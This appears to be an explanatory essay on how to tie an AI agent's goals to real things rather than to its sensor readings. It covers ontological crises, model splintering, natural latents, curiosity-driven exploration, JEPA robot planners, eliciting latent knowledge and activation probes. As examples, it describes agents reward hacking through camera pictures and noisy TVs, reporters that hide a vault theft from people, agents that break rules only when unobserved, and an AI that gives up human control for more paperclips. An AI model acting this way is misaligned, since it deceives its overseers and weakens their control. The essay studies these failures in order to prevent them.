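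A chemist who valued diamonds and then learned about nuclei would redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, and would still value diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula. An agent is more likely to need rebinding because it found a more efficient representation than because it discovered new physics. With limited computing power, it might represent an airplane by its wings when calculating lift and by its atoms when doing chemistry, and it would have to translate its goal whenever it changed such representations.

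Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models written in a language of causes and effects, so that designers could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Alternatively, a program could search the model for something with the structure of diamond, and search again whenever the model changes. If the program found several matches, the agent would ask its programmers. But the agent also has to find the programmers in its model. If it defines programmers as consisting of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to find them.

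A commenter on the article thinks this worry is misplaced because an agent would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and the same learning process should still work under the new physics. In a later comment, they call the problem an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. This is a good objection to goals that designers define by hand. But the commenter doesn't explain how a goal would keep referring to a learned concept while the concept changes, and agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

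### Values that refer to a person's own model

In the diamond problem, the designers know what they mean by "diamond" and have to find that concept in the agent's model. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* adds that people's own concepts may not refer to anything. People value trees, cars and other people, all of which are latent variables in their world models. Someone may also care whether ghosts are happy. This person wants the ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are, but ghosts do not exist.

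An AI that is supposed to help a person whose world model is wrong will predict badly if it uses that model, because it inherits the person's errors. It could use a better model instead, but the things the person cares about may have no counterpart there.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but the person notices it only if the pictures show news reports of mass graves. The AI may learn that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but would then have to foresee their effects. Premodern people could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering, because their world models didn't include it.

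We can learn even less about a person's values from their behavior than from their rankings. A person may care about strangers they can never affect, so none of their choices depends on how much they care.

Ghosts are an easy case in one respect, since most people who stop believing in them still want to protect their families. In the discussion that followed the essay, depression serves as a harder case. People speak of depression as a single condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and other symptoms, while many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Describing how often every combination of five yes-or-no symptoms occurs takes 31 probabilities, but only 11 if one hidden yes-or-no condition explains how the symptoms go together. A mind with limited memory therefore has a reason to assume a single hidden condition, whether or not anything in the brain corresponds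 to it.

Suppose people want to cure depression, and an AI models the web of symptoms in detail but has no variable for depression. It should not settle for convincing people that they are cured, and it would do worse if it gave up its better model. It could look for the closest translation of "depression" into its own terms, but there may be no good one.

Another standard proposed in the discussion is that people should have reason to believe the AI's estimates about depression are accurate, perhaps more accurate than their own. Many people already trust a good psychiatrist in this way. Agreement between the AI's estimates and people's own would not be enough, because the AI could achieve it by deceiving them. But the proposed standard would be hard to apply, since people would have to judge the AI's reliability on something it understands better than they do.

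### A corridor with one more square

A sensory goal never needs translating because, as Peter de Blanc points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an agent's sensors can keep delivering the same kinds of readings even when it replaces its whole model of the world. AIXI could move from classical to quantum physics without becoming unsure what its reward is. But if an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, the goal no longer has a clear meaning once the agent adopts a model without atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He still prefers goals about the world, because an agent may manipulate a reward signal.

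His solution is a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, a new state *x* gets the utility U(φ(x)). Where the match is uncertain, φ assigns a probability to each old state, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc looks for the φ that lets the two models simulate each other as well as possible, together with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. To test a pair of maps, one translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. This should give the same answer as the new model does directly:

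φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ for every action,

where T₀ and T₁ are the rules by which actions change the state in the old and new models. The reverse test should also work, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc's program adds up the mismatches and adjusts both maps step by step to reduce the total.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program's best map gives these probabilities:

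| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so the old squares had utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The map turns these into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. This is an easy case, though, because the agent's sensors report the right end directly. The goal "my sensor reports the right end" would have still worked after the discovery without any map.

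The same table can translate a harder goal. Suppose the agent was supposed to stand on the old second square, which looks the same as the third. The old utilities were 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the new ones are 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The new second and fourth squares are each next to an end, like the old second and third, so they correspond to those squares and keep their utilities of 1 and 0. The middle square is next to neither end and resembles both old inner squares equally, so it gets about half the full value.

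A value of one half for the middle square may be wrong whatever the designers meant. In the old corridor, the second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right. In the new corridor, the second square is still one step from the left end, but the square two steps from the right is now the third, in the middle. If the designers were measuring from the left, the middle square should be worth 0. If they were measuring from the right, it should be worth 1 and the second square 0. Nothing in the two models indicates which they intended. The half value can also change what the agent does. If the agent stood on the middle square and had a 40 percent chance of reaching the second one, with failure worth 0, it would stay put, because 0.503 is more than 0.4.

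De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too demanding for large models. The method requires both models to have a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions. Even in the corridor, the program reached several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. Translation also loses some information. Translating the old second square into the new corridor and back gives the right square with a probability of about 0.85.

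### Cases the old model did not distinguish

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, studies this problem under the name *model splintering*. A new model often makes distinctions the old one lacked, so there may be several reasonable ways to extend the old goal.

Imagine that the robot's early model describes fruit only by color, and that all the orange fruit it has met came from purebred apricot trees. A later model also represents ancestry. Let *O* be 1 for orange fruit and *D* be 1 for fruit from a purebred apricot tree. For any number *a*, the score

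a·O + (1 − a)·D

agrees with the old goal on every piece of fruit so far. Then a grower delivers an orange hybrid of apricot and plum, for which *O* is 1 and *D* is 0. Its score is *a*, which could be anything, so the goal has splintered. Not every new distinction has this effect. If the robot learns that some purebred apricots are a slightly darker orange, both ways of extending the goal still treat them alike.

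The toy robot with weights for the apricot and the button had a similar ambiguity, but its designers knew the answer they wanted, while here they may not have one yet. Arbital gives the example of a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. People face a similar decision about chimpanzees when they start thinking of a person as a collection of mental abilities, only some of which chimpanzees have, rather than as an indivisible thing. They could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much chimpanzees matter.

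Armstrong's approach focuses on the step from one imperfect model to the next. Designers don't need a definition of an apricot that works in every possible universe if they have a good way to handle the next hard case. When a goal splinters, the agent can treat this as a sign to be careful or ask for guidance. It could choose a plan that does well under every reasonable extension of the goal, such as delivering an ordinary apricot instead of the hybrid. The robot in inverse reward design similarly avoided the lava. AIXI would not detect anything unusual, because it shifts weight between programs after every observation.

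This depends on a way to tell which extensions are reasonable. Strange extensions always exist, such as "orange fruit, except the piece that arrives next Tuesday". A rule to exclude them needs a measure of simplicity, which depends on the terms the agent uses. Armstrong presents a version of the theory in a set of slides, based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. He lists transitions between models among the things this version does not make easy to understand.

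One participant in the discussion of model splintering instead recommends a common engineering practice, defining the reward only over sensor readings and motor commands. Improvements to the model leave these unchanged, which prevents splintering, but a photograph placed in front of the camera could again earn the agent its reward.

### Do good models share the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if all good models of the world had roughly the same variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth suggests that good models would share some concepts, such as trees, though not ghosts. You can learn about other trees by examining one, and even an alien with a very different world model could notice that.

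Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, list several signs that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to. Researchers find recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and they can sometimes graft part of one network onto another. *Representing Beauty* (2025) discusses a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of input, become more alike as they improve because they all approach the same statistical structure of reality.

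Wentworth and Lorell go on to prove when two agents must share a concept. Alice and Bob have different world models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains the connection between these parts with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob's does so with Λ_B. A latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
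- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it from any small region of the gas, and once you know it, the exact positions of molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant region.

If Λ_A is natural and Λ_B satisfies mediation, then Λ_B determines Λ_A. Mediation means that Λ_B must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Λ_A because either part alone determines it. Conversely, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he chooses, only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation.

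The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. If all biases are equally likely, one batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

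Whether a concept is natural depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. If they are two photographs of the plate, each shows the color of the fruit but neither shows whether the fruit is wax, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a variable for real apricots. If they are the tastes of the two halves of the fruit, each is enough to detect wax. Depression fails the redundancy condition if no single symptom is enough to determine whether a person has it.

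Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent has learned something about X₁ and X₂ that people don't know. It shows only that Bob's variable contains the information, not how Alice can extract it. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for using unsatisfactory examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. One reader of the essay worries that chairs vary so much in form that they may have only their use for sitting in common.

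Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give the convergence claim mixed support. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that models of different languages arrive at a shared structure for representing sentences, and used these representations to model human brain activity. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may acquire human concepts from it. The result is weaker evidence about an agent that learns mainly from cameras and its own actions.

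*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) examined the internal representations of models that solve visual puzzles. The benchmark groups the puzzles by human concepts such as order, count and "same or different". The models' representations grouped them more by the operation needed to solve them. For example, puzzles that involve moving an object often clustered together even if they belonged to different concepts. The models had found a real pattern in the puzzles, but not mainly the one the benchmark's designers had in mind.

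In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), networks given abstract descriptions were more accurate (0.93 to 0.99) than networks given images, but their responses were less like people's, even among versions with similar accuracy. Beyond a certain size, enlarging one type of image network raised its accuracy without making its responses more humanlike, and another type became less humanlike as it grew. These networks are much smaller than current language models, and similar concepts can still produce different mistakes. But the results are evidence against the idea that better performance alone brings a model closer to human concepts.

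A network may also represent a concept imperfectly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures this by training a classifier to recognize shapes from a network's responses to red objects, then testing it on blue ones. If the network represented shape separately from color, the classifier would work equally well on both. The paper observes that networks in realistic settings seldom separate such properties perfectly, and that the separation can improve or worsen during training.

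Correct answers can hide these differences. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that tests designed for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. A person who can describe how an apricot grows, tastes and ripens is unlikely to mistake a wax copy for a real one, but a model could give the same description even if its variable for apricots also responds to wax copies.

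## Finding the goal's variables inside a trained network

If Turner is right that genes cannot refer directly to learned concepts, engineers have an advantage over the genome. They can train the world model first, look inside it for a variable that tracks apricots, and define the goal in terms of that variable. The evaluator then takes the network's internal state *z* as its input instead of the picture. An apricot and a photograph of one may produce identical camera images but different internal states, if the network has recorded how each came to be in front of the camera.

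The hard part is finding the right part of *z*. A large network has thousands of internal numbers, and nobody has labeled them.

### From pixels to learned features

Research on curiosity gave an early reason to score features instead of pixels. When ordinary rewards are rare, designers can give an agent a bonus whenever its world model predicts badly, so that it seeks out places it doesn't yet understand. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why this fails if the bonus depends on pixels. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze can never predict each leaf's position in the next picture, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching the leaves.

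Their remedy trains two networks together. One turns each picture into a short list of features φ, and has to work out from the features before and after a step which action the agent took. The other predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The bonus is proportional to

‖φ̂(next) − φ(next)‖²,

the squared difference between the predicted features and the actual ones. Leaves reveal nothing about the agent's actions, so the features have no reason to record them.

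Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze where the only reward lay about 270 steps from the start. An agent without a curiosity bonus never learned to reach it, but two curious agents did, one pixel-based and one feature-based. When random noise replaced 40 percent of every picture, the feature-based agent still got a perfect score, but the pixel-based agent did much worse. With no noise and the reward 350 steps away, the feature-based agent succeeded in 66 percent of runs and the pixel-based agent in none.

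In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents in 54 environments with curiosity as their only reward. Pixels worked badly everywhere. But a network with random, untrained features did almost as well as Pathak's method on Atari games, where the learned features did better in only 55 percent of cases. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because the games are visually simple. They also warn that features trained to reveal the agent's actions may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect. In the apricot room, such features might leave out a visitor who swaps the fruit.

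They also set up a problem that using features did not prevent. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. If there are eight equally likely channels, even a perfect world model gives each one a probability of 1/8, so every switch brings log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, no matter how often the agent repeats it. A new room might bring 5 bits on the first visit and almost nothing by the tenth. In the experiment, the television drastically slowed the search for the goal, although some agents eventually reached it reliably. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the action as a remote control. Because the agent causes the noise on the screen by using the remote, features that track the agent's influence include that noise.

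*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the mistake as confusing uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which more experience can remove, with uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world, which it cannot. The size of a prediction error does not distinguish the two. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the television as reward hacking and suggests rewarding the agent for changes in the error rather than for the error itself. Suppose the error is 4 in front of the television and 1 elsewhere. The original bonus totals 400 for watching 100 steps. The altered bonus, ignoring discounting, is 3 when the agent starts watching, 0 while it watches, and −3 when it looks away.

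Learned features therefore removed one kind of irrelevant detail, but the agent still pursued surprise, because the formula measured that instead of the exploration the designers wanted.

### Goals given as pictures

Robots now use learned features to pursue particular goals. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Given a clip with some parts missing, the network predicts learned features of those parts rather than their pixels. This favors things it can predict, such as the path of a moving object, over unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

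The researchers then froze this network and trained another to predict how the features change after a robot's action. They used less than 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards and no information about which task the robot was doing or whether it succeeded. The resulting world model has no goal until someone gives it a picture of the desired outcome.

The frozen network converts this picture into goal features z_g. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that minimizes

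‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the features predicted after *T* steps and the goal features. It tries 800 sequences, samples new ones around the best, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out only the first action before it takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions and also received its goals as pictures. Each rate below averages ten trials in each laboratory:

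| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three pictures of the object: in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot switched from one picture to the next after fixed numbers of steps, so the pictures contained part of the plan.

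A later system from Meta needs only one picture of the final state. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 robot datasets. The largest model succeeded in 67 percent of trials at grasping, 50 percent at lifting an object and 27 percent at pick-and-place. Larger models predicted future features more accurately, and robots using them generally succeeded more often. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping.

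These systems have no separate learned value function that could generalize in an unwanted way, because the planner applies the goal score directly to every future it simulates. If the score captures what the designers want, the remaining errors come from the world model and the search.

But the score still depends on a picture. In V-JEPA 2, the frozen network processes each robot camera frame separately, and the predictor learns to match the features of the next frame. If someone held the goal picture in front of the lens, the features would be close to z_g, and an accurate predictor would forecast this. The proof about identical pictures therefore applies here. There is no evidence that these robots have tried this trick. They plan a few short movements at a time and have no photographs within reach. RoboJEPA's real robot also has a second camera on its wrist, which would still record the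 real scene if a picture covered the first camera's view.

A goal picture also specifies things nobody asked for, such as the position of the arm, the lighting and whatever else is on the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misplaced arm adds 30 to the distance and an empty plate adds 2. The planner then scores an empty plate with the arm in the right place as better than an apricot on the plate with the arm off to one side. A plan that gets both right would score best, but if the predicted distances are wrong by 3 or more, the planner may not distinguish it from a plan that gets only the arm right.

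In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) describe how an object's position and orientation can be easy to read from a JEPA world model's features and yet barely affect the distance between two feature lists. The model then contains the information the task needs, but that information has little effect on the goal. Their method adjusts the features during training so that distances between them correlate with distances in the relevant physical state, and it improved success at moving objects and at navigation. The designers must know which parts of the state matter and be able to measure them during training, which is practical for a block on a table but harder for a concept like health.

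In one of RoboJEPA's simulated tasks, the robot has to push an object and then return to its starting position. The task was designed this way to make the object's position the only difference between the first picture and the goal picture. No model succeeded until its training had used around 10²² computing operations, far more than the models needed to learn to move the arm to a given position.

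Planning in features also makes the plan harder for people to check. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds per action, compared with 4 minutes for a model that generates video, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that the faster model produces no picture a person could look at. Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder that turns predicted features back into video. However, for every frame the world model predicts, the decoder adds three more to smooth the motion, so the video only partly shows what the world model predicted. Even a perfect video would show only what the camera would see.

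### Searching for a variable that fits a description

Designers could describe the thing they care about and search the world model for a match, instead of comparing whole feature lists. Hibbard assumed that some algorithm could do this. An informal post, *Half-baked idea*, proposes such an algorithm for an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera and should care about the animals, not their images.

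The designers list some properties of the animals in the video, such as their size, their relative speed and the fact that they move continuously. The AI then looks for a world model that contains objects with these properties. It may instead find the moving patches on the screen, which have the same properties. The post therefore proposes choosing the model with the most matching objects, since the world contains far more animals than the camera shows. The search also needs a limit on the model's complexity, because a model could otherwise include any number of made-up matching objects.

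The post explains why the search should find things that people recognize. Its example is a video game in which small balls make up every object, and individual balls keep swapping places in a way that looks random. A player can easily control where a box goes, but not the individual balls or the particles of light that bounce off it. The post argues that people mostly care about things they can affect through ordinary activities like walking and pushing, so a search for such things would select the box.

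One commenter objects that the AI might find the listed properties in atoms, quantum fields or an animal's individual cells, and that the method leaves too much work to whoever writes the list. The post's author replies that the proposal assumes an easily interpretable model, in which designers can distinguish real strawberries from pictures of them.

That assumption brings back much of the original problem. Under the method, matching objects outnumber images because images are part of reality and so count as matches too. An AI could then satisfy the goal by filling the world with screens. For the apricot robot, a wax copy is the right size and moves just like the fruit. To exclude it, the designers would have to add weight, taste or ripening to the list, and they would need to know in advance which imitations the robot might find.

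### A reporter for a guarded diamond

If the world model represents what happened, designers might try to extract that information directly. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty of this, which they called the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its world model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose videos look good. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still in place. People would approve these plans because the diamond appears safe, even though the world model may represent the theft as part of predicting the video.

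The proposed solution is a *reporter*, a network that takes the internal state *z* and a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and returns an answer. To train it, people watch many videos, answer the questions, and adjust the reporter until it gives the same answers.

Two very different reporters can pass this training. A direct translator reports what the world model represents about the diamond. A human simulator uses the same internal state to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Write the answer of the first as D(z) and the answer of the second as H(z). In every case where people answer correctly,

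D(z) = H(z),

so training on these cases gives both reporters the same score. They differ in the case with the thief, where D(z) is "no" and H(z) is "yes".

Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and are wrong about 10 because of a well-placed screen. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favors the human simulator. If people remove the doubtful videos, the two match the remaining labels equally well, but training still doesn't favor the direct translator.

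The designers could give the people who answer the questions better instruments, such as a scale and a device that tests the diamond's hardness. This makes the labels more accurate and rules out reporters that predict the judgement of someone with only a camera. But a reporter that predicts the judgement of someone with the camera, scale and hardness tester still matches every label, and it fails when a thief fools all three. Christiano and his coauthors also considered penalties on complicated or slow reporters. For each penalty, they could describe a case where training would still favour the human simulator. For instance, the world model might represent diamonds in such unfamiliar terms that translating them is more complicated than predicting a person's judgement.

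This argument shows that correct answers in training don't guarantee a direct translator, but not that training will usually produce a human simulator. Which one training produces depends on what the network already represents and which of the two answers is easier to extract from it.

V-JEPA 2 has something like a reporter. Assran and colleagues connected its video network, which had learned without any text, to a large language model that answers questions about videos. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, two tests of video understanding. So engineers can connect a network's internal states to words after it has learned from video. But people can check the answers by watching the videos, so both kinds of reporter could score equally well.

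To tell them apart, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the ordinary evidence is misleading. Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of such cases in 2023. In each case, several measurements are meant to show whether an event occurred, but all of them may be positive either because it occurred or because something tampered with them. The researchers tested whether methods that use a language model's internal states could detect the tampering. These methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible performance. In terms of the diamond problem, the internal states contain usable evidence of a theft, but the available methods miss part of it.

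### Reading activations directly

A *probe* is a simpler kind of reporter that answers one fixed question. Researchers freeze a trained network, record its activations on labeled examples and train a small model to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the labels in some form.

Assran and colleagues used probes to compare what different networks had learned. On a test that requires recognizing movements, a probe on V-JEPA 2 was right 77.3 percent of the time, while probes on three networks trained on still images scored between 49.9 and 55.4 percent. Another probe predicted what a cook would do one second later. In one error, it predicted that the cook would put down a package of spices when the package contained tea. This probe could choose only from a fixed list of actions, and any evaluator built this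 way has the same kind of limit. For example, a probe whose only labels are "apricot" and "no apricot" cannot classify a fruit as an apricot-plum hybrid.

A probe can become part of a goal if the planner applies it to imagined states. For the apricot robot, the probe would estimate from each predicted *z* how likely it is that an apricot is on the plate, and the planner would choose the actions that lead to the highest estimate. The arm's position and the lighting would not affect the estimate, as long as the probe has learned to ignore them. The network that detects finished tasks in *Dream to Remember* works in a similar way.

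Probes are useful mainly if they still work where people can't check the answer. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this with language models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple probe on the middle layers could often find the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. In separating true statements from false ones, the best probes recovered 89 percent of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in the probe's training set.

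This is encouraging, because a probe that only predicted the model's output would have failed. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to make errors when a keyword appeared, and it retained the correct answers because training still required them for every other prompt. An agent that discovers something its designers don't know might represent it in a form that no probe trained on familiar cases would detect.

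Labels matter as much for a probe as they do for a reporter. If people label apricots by sight, a probe that detects "looks like an apricot" fits the labels as well as one that detects "is an apricot". If they cut open every fruit in a sample and label the wax copies correctly, the first probe makes errors and training can reject it. Designers can do this for a few hundred pieces of fruit and then use the probe on thousands of uncut ones. Training an agent against a probe or other readout can make the readout unreliable, because the agent's internal states can change to produce a good reading even when the property it used to indicate is absent.

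Byrnes argues that, despite such difficulties, an evaluator should read the agent's thoughts. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He expects such functions eventually to produce agents that behave well only when they might get caught. The curiosity bonus is one of the few reward functions that are not behaviorist, since it depends on the agent's own predictions.

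He thinks human social motives also work differently. Suppose someone important made a confusing remark to you an hour ago, and you have just realized it was a compliment. You feel pleased, although nothing has happened around you. On his account, circuits in the brain detect the thought and reward it.

Byrnes illustrates why this matters with an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers to prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV if Byrnes lets a speck of dust get into the eye of an alien so distant that no signal from it can reach Earth. He accepts. By the tenth day, the offer is a cup of bubble tea for his spouse in return for the destruction of a planet with billions of happy aliens. He refuses, though nobody would find out. He compares himself with a laboratory AI that gets more and more chances to break rules unnoticed. A behaviorist reward function never penalizes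 the AI for this, so it learns that breaking rules in secret is fine. Byrnes, however, expects to feel bad whenever he thinks about the aliens, so even a secret act can have consequences for him.

The comparison is a thought experiment, and people do plenty of harm in secret. It also relies on a detector that recognizes suffering in creatures without faces or human voices, an ability Byrnes explains by learned resemblance. An AI would need a readout that generalizes as far, and to the right cases. His hypothesis about people gives designers something to look for, but it doesn't provide that readout.

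A reward for thoughts also creates a new way to get reward without changing the world. Byrnes believes that people imagine how they look to others constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, because imagining approval is slightly rewarding each time. He considers this a main source of pride, and of people's willingness to follow norms when they are alone. But an agent with such a reward could also spend its time on whichever thoughts earn the most reward. If a readout rewarded the apricot robot whenever its internal state represented an apricot on the plate, imagining one there might be enough to earn the reward. Designers would need a readout that distinguishes the robot's belief about the actual plate from plans, memories and daydreams that use the same concept.

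### Goals stated in words

A language model makes a concept much easier to find, because it has learned how people use the word "apricot" and a great deal about how apricots grow, taste and differ from wax ones. Designers can name the goal without knowing which neurons encode it. For example, they can give the model a description of an outcome, ask whether there is an apricot on the plate, and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

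Some language models already learn from rewards that another language model calculates by interpreting a written specification or constitution, as a commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* notes. Byrnes, in the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, distinguishes a reward function, which has to be executable code, from a plan for an agent's motives, which people usually write in ordinary language. He says such plans tend to leave out the step of finding which learned variables correspond to a human, a shutdown switch or a person's desires. A language model can do part of this step because it lets a sentence work as part of the program.

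The concept is then available in the language model but not necessarily in the robot's world model. If the language model receives only the camera picture, it will answer "yes" to a good photograph. To judge what the robot's world model represents, the language model needs an accurate description of the robot's internal state, which the reporter has to produce. Assran and colleagues list goals in language as future work for their robots.

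Some robots already take instructions in words. Zholus and colleagues ran two of them, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, on the same tasks as their own system:

| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The robots with written goals did best at the task that was hardest for the robot with picture goals, and π₀.₅ never managed to lift an object. Zholus and colleagues suspect that words like "lift" are too rare in the robot data used to train these models, which consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks. They caution that the comparison is loose because the systems differ in training as well as in goal format. If they are right, the example shows that a model can have a word in its vocabulary without reliably connecting that word to its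 actions.

An agent can understand a goal perfectly and still not pursue it. Byrnes points out that if programmers reverse the sign of the reward in a program like AlphaZero, it becomes extremely good at losing. It needs the same understanding of the rules to lose on purpose as to win. Similarly, an agent that recognizes lies can use this ability to avoid lying or to lie more convincingly.

The same commenter says that pretraining on text gives a language model many possible ways to behave, and that reinforcement learning selects among them. The commenter thinks it is more accurate to describe this as selecting behavior, in which any goals are only weakly implicit, than as selecting goals from what the model has already learned. For example, a coding model has the concepts "write a correct program" and "make the tests pass", but rewards that fit both don't determine which one will guide its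 choices.

A planner could use the named concept directly. Byrnes asks why anyone who had code that fully captured the intended motive would use reinforcement learning instead of putting the code in the planner. V-JEPA 2's planner uses a goal image directly. With a goal in words, the planner would search for the plan with the highest score from the language model. This search would also find plans whose scores are too high, just as best-of-*n* sampling found outputs that the reward models of Gao and colleagues scored too highly.

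Another commenter on *Reward Function Design* would avoid having to locate the goal. Designers would make the AI averse to risk and pay it for good work, so that it prefers a small, safe payment to a risky attempt to take over, whatever it wants to buy. In one such utility function, resources *w* are worth 1 − e^(−w). A certain payment of 2 is then worth about 0.86, while a 50% chance of unlimited resources is worth only 0.5. The commenter believes this makes the AI's other values irrelevant to safety. But someone still has to decide whether the work deserves payment, and that evaluator might still mistake the robot's wax apricot for a real one.

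Hard cases remain even when the agent has the right concept and uses it to choose plans. *Reward Function Design* includes a simplified proposal for an AI that makes paperclips while people stay in charge. The AI rates how well each plan matches the concepts "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two ratings. Byrnes chose the word "remain" because an AI could otherwise take control now and return it much later.

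Suppose the AI averages the ratings. A plan rated 0.6 for paperclips and 0.95 for control scores 0.775. A plan rated 1.0 for paperclips and 0.6 for control scores 0.8, so the AI chooses it and gives up much human control for more paperclips. The designers could set a minimum rating for control, but would then have to decide what deserves that rating. For example, people who approve every decision an AI proposes, without being able to follow its reasons, are in control in one sense but not in another. A language model can describe both senses, but the designers have to choose which one they mean.
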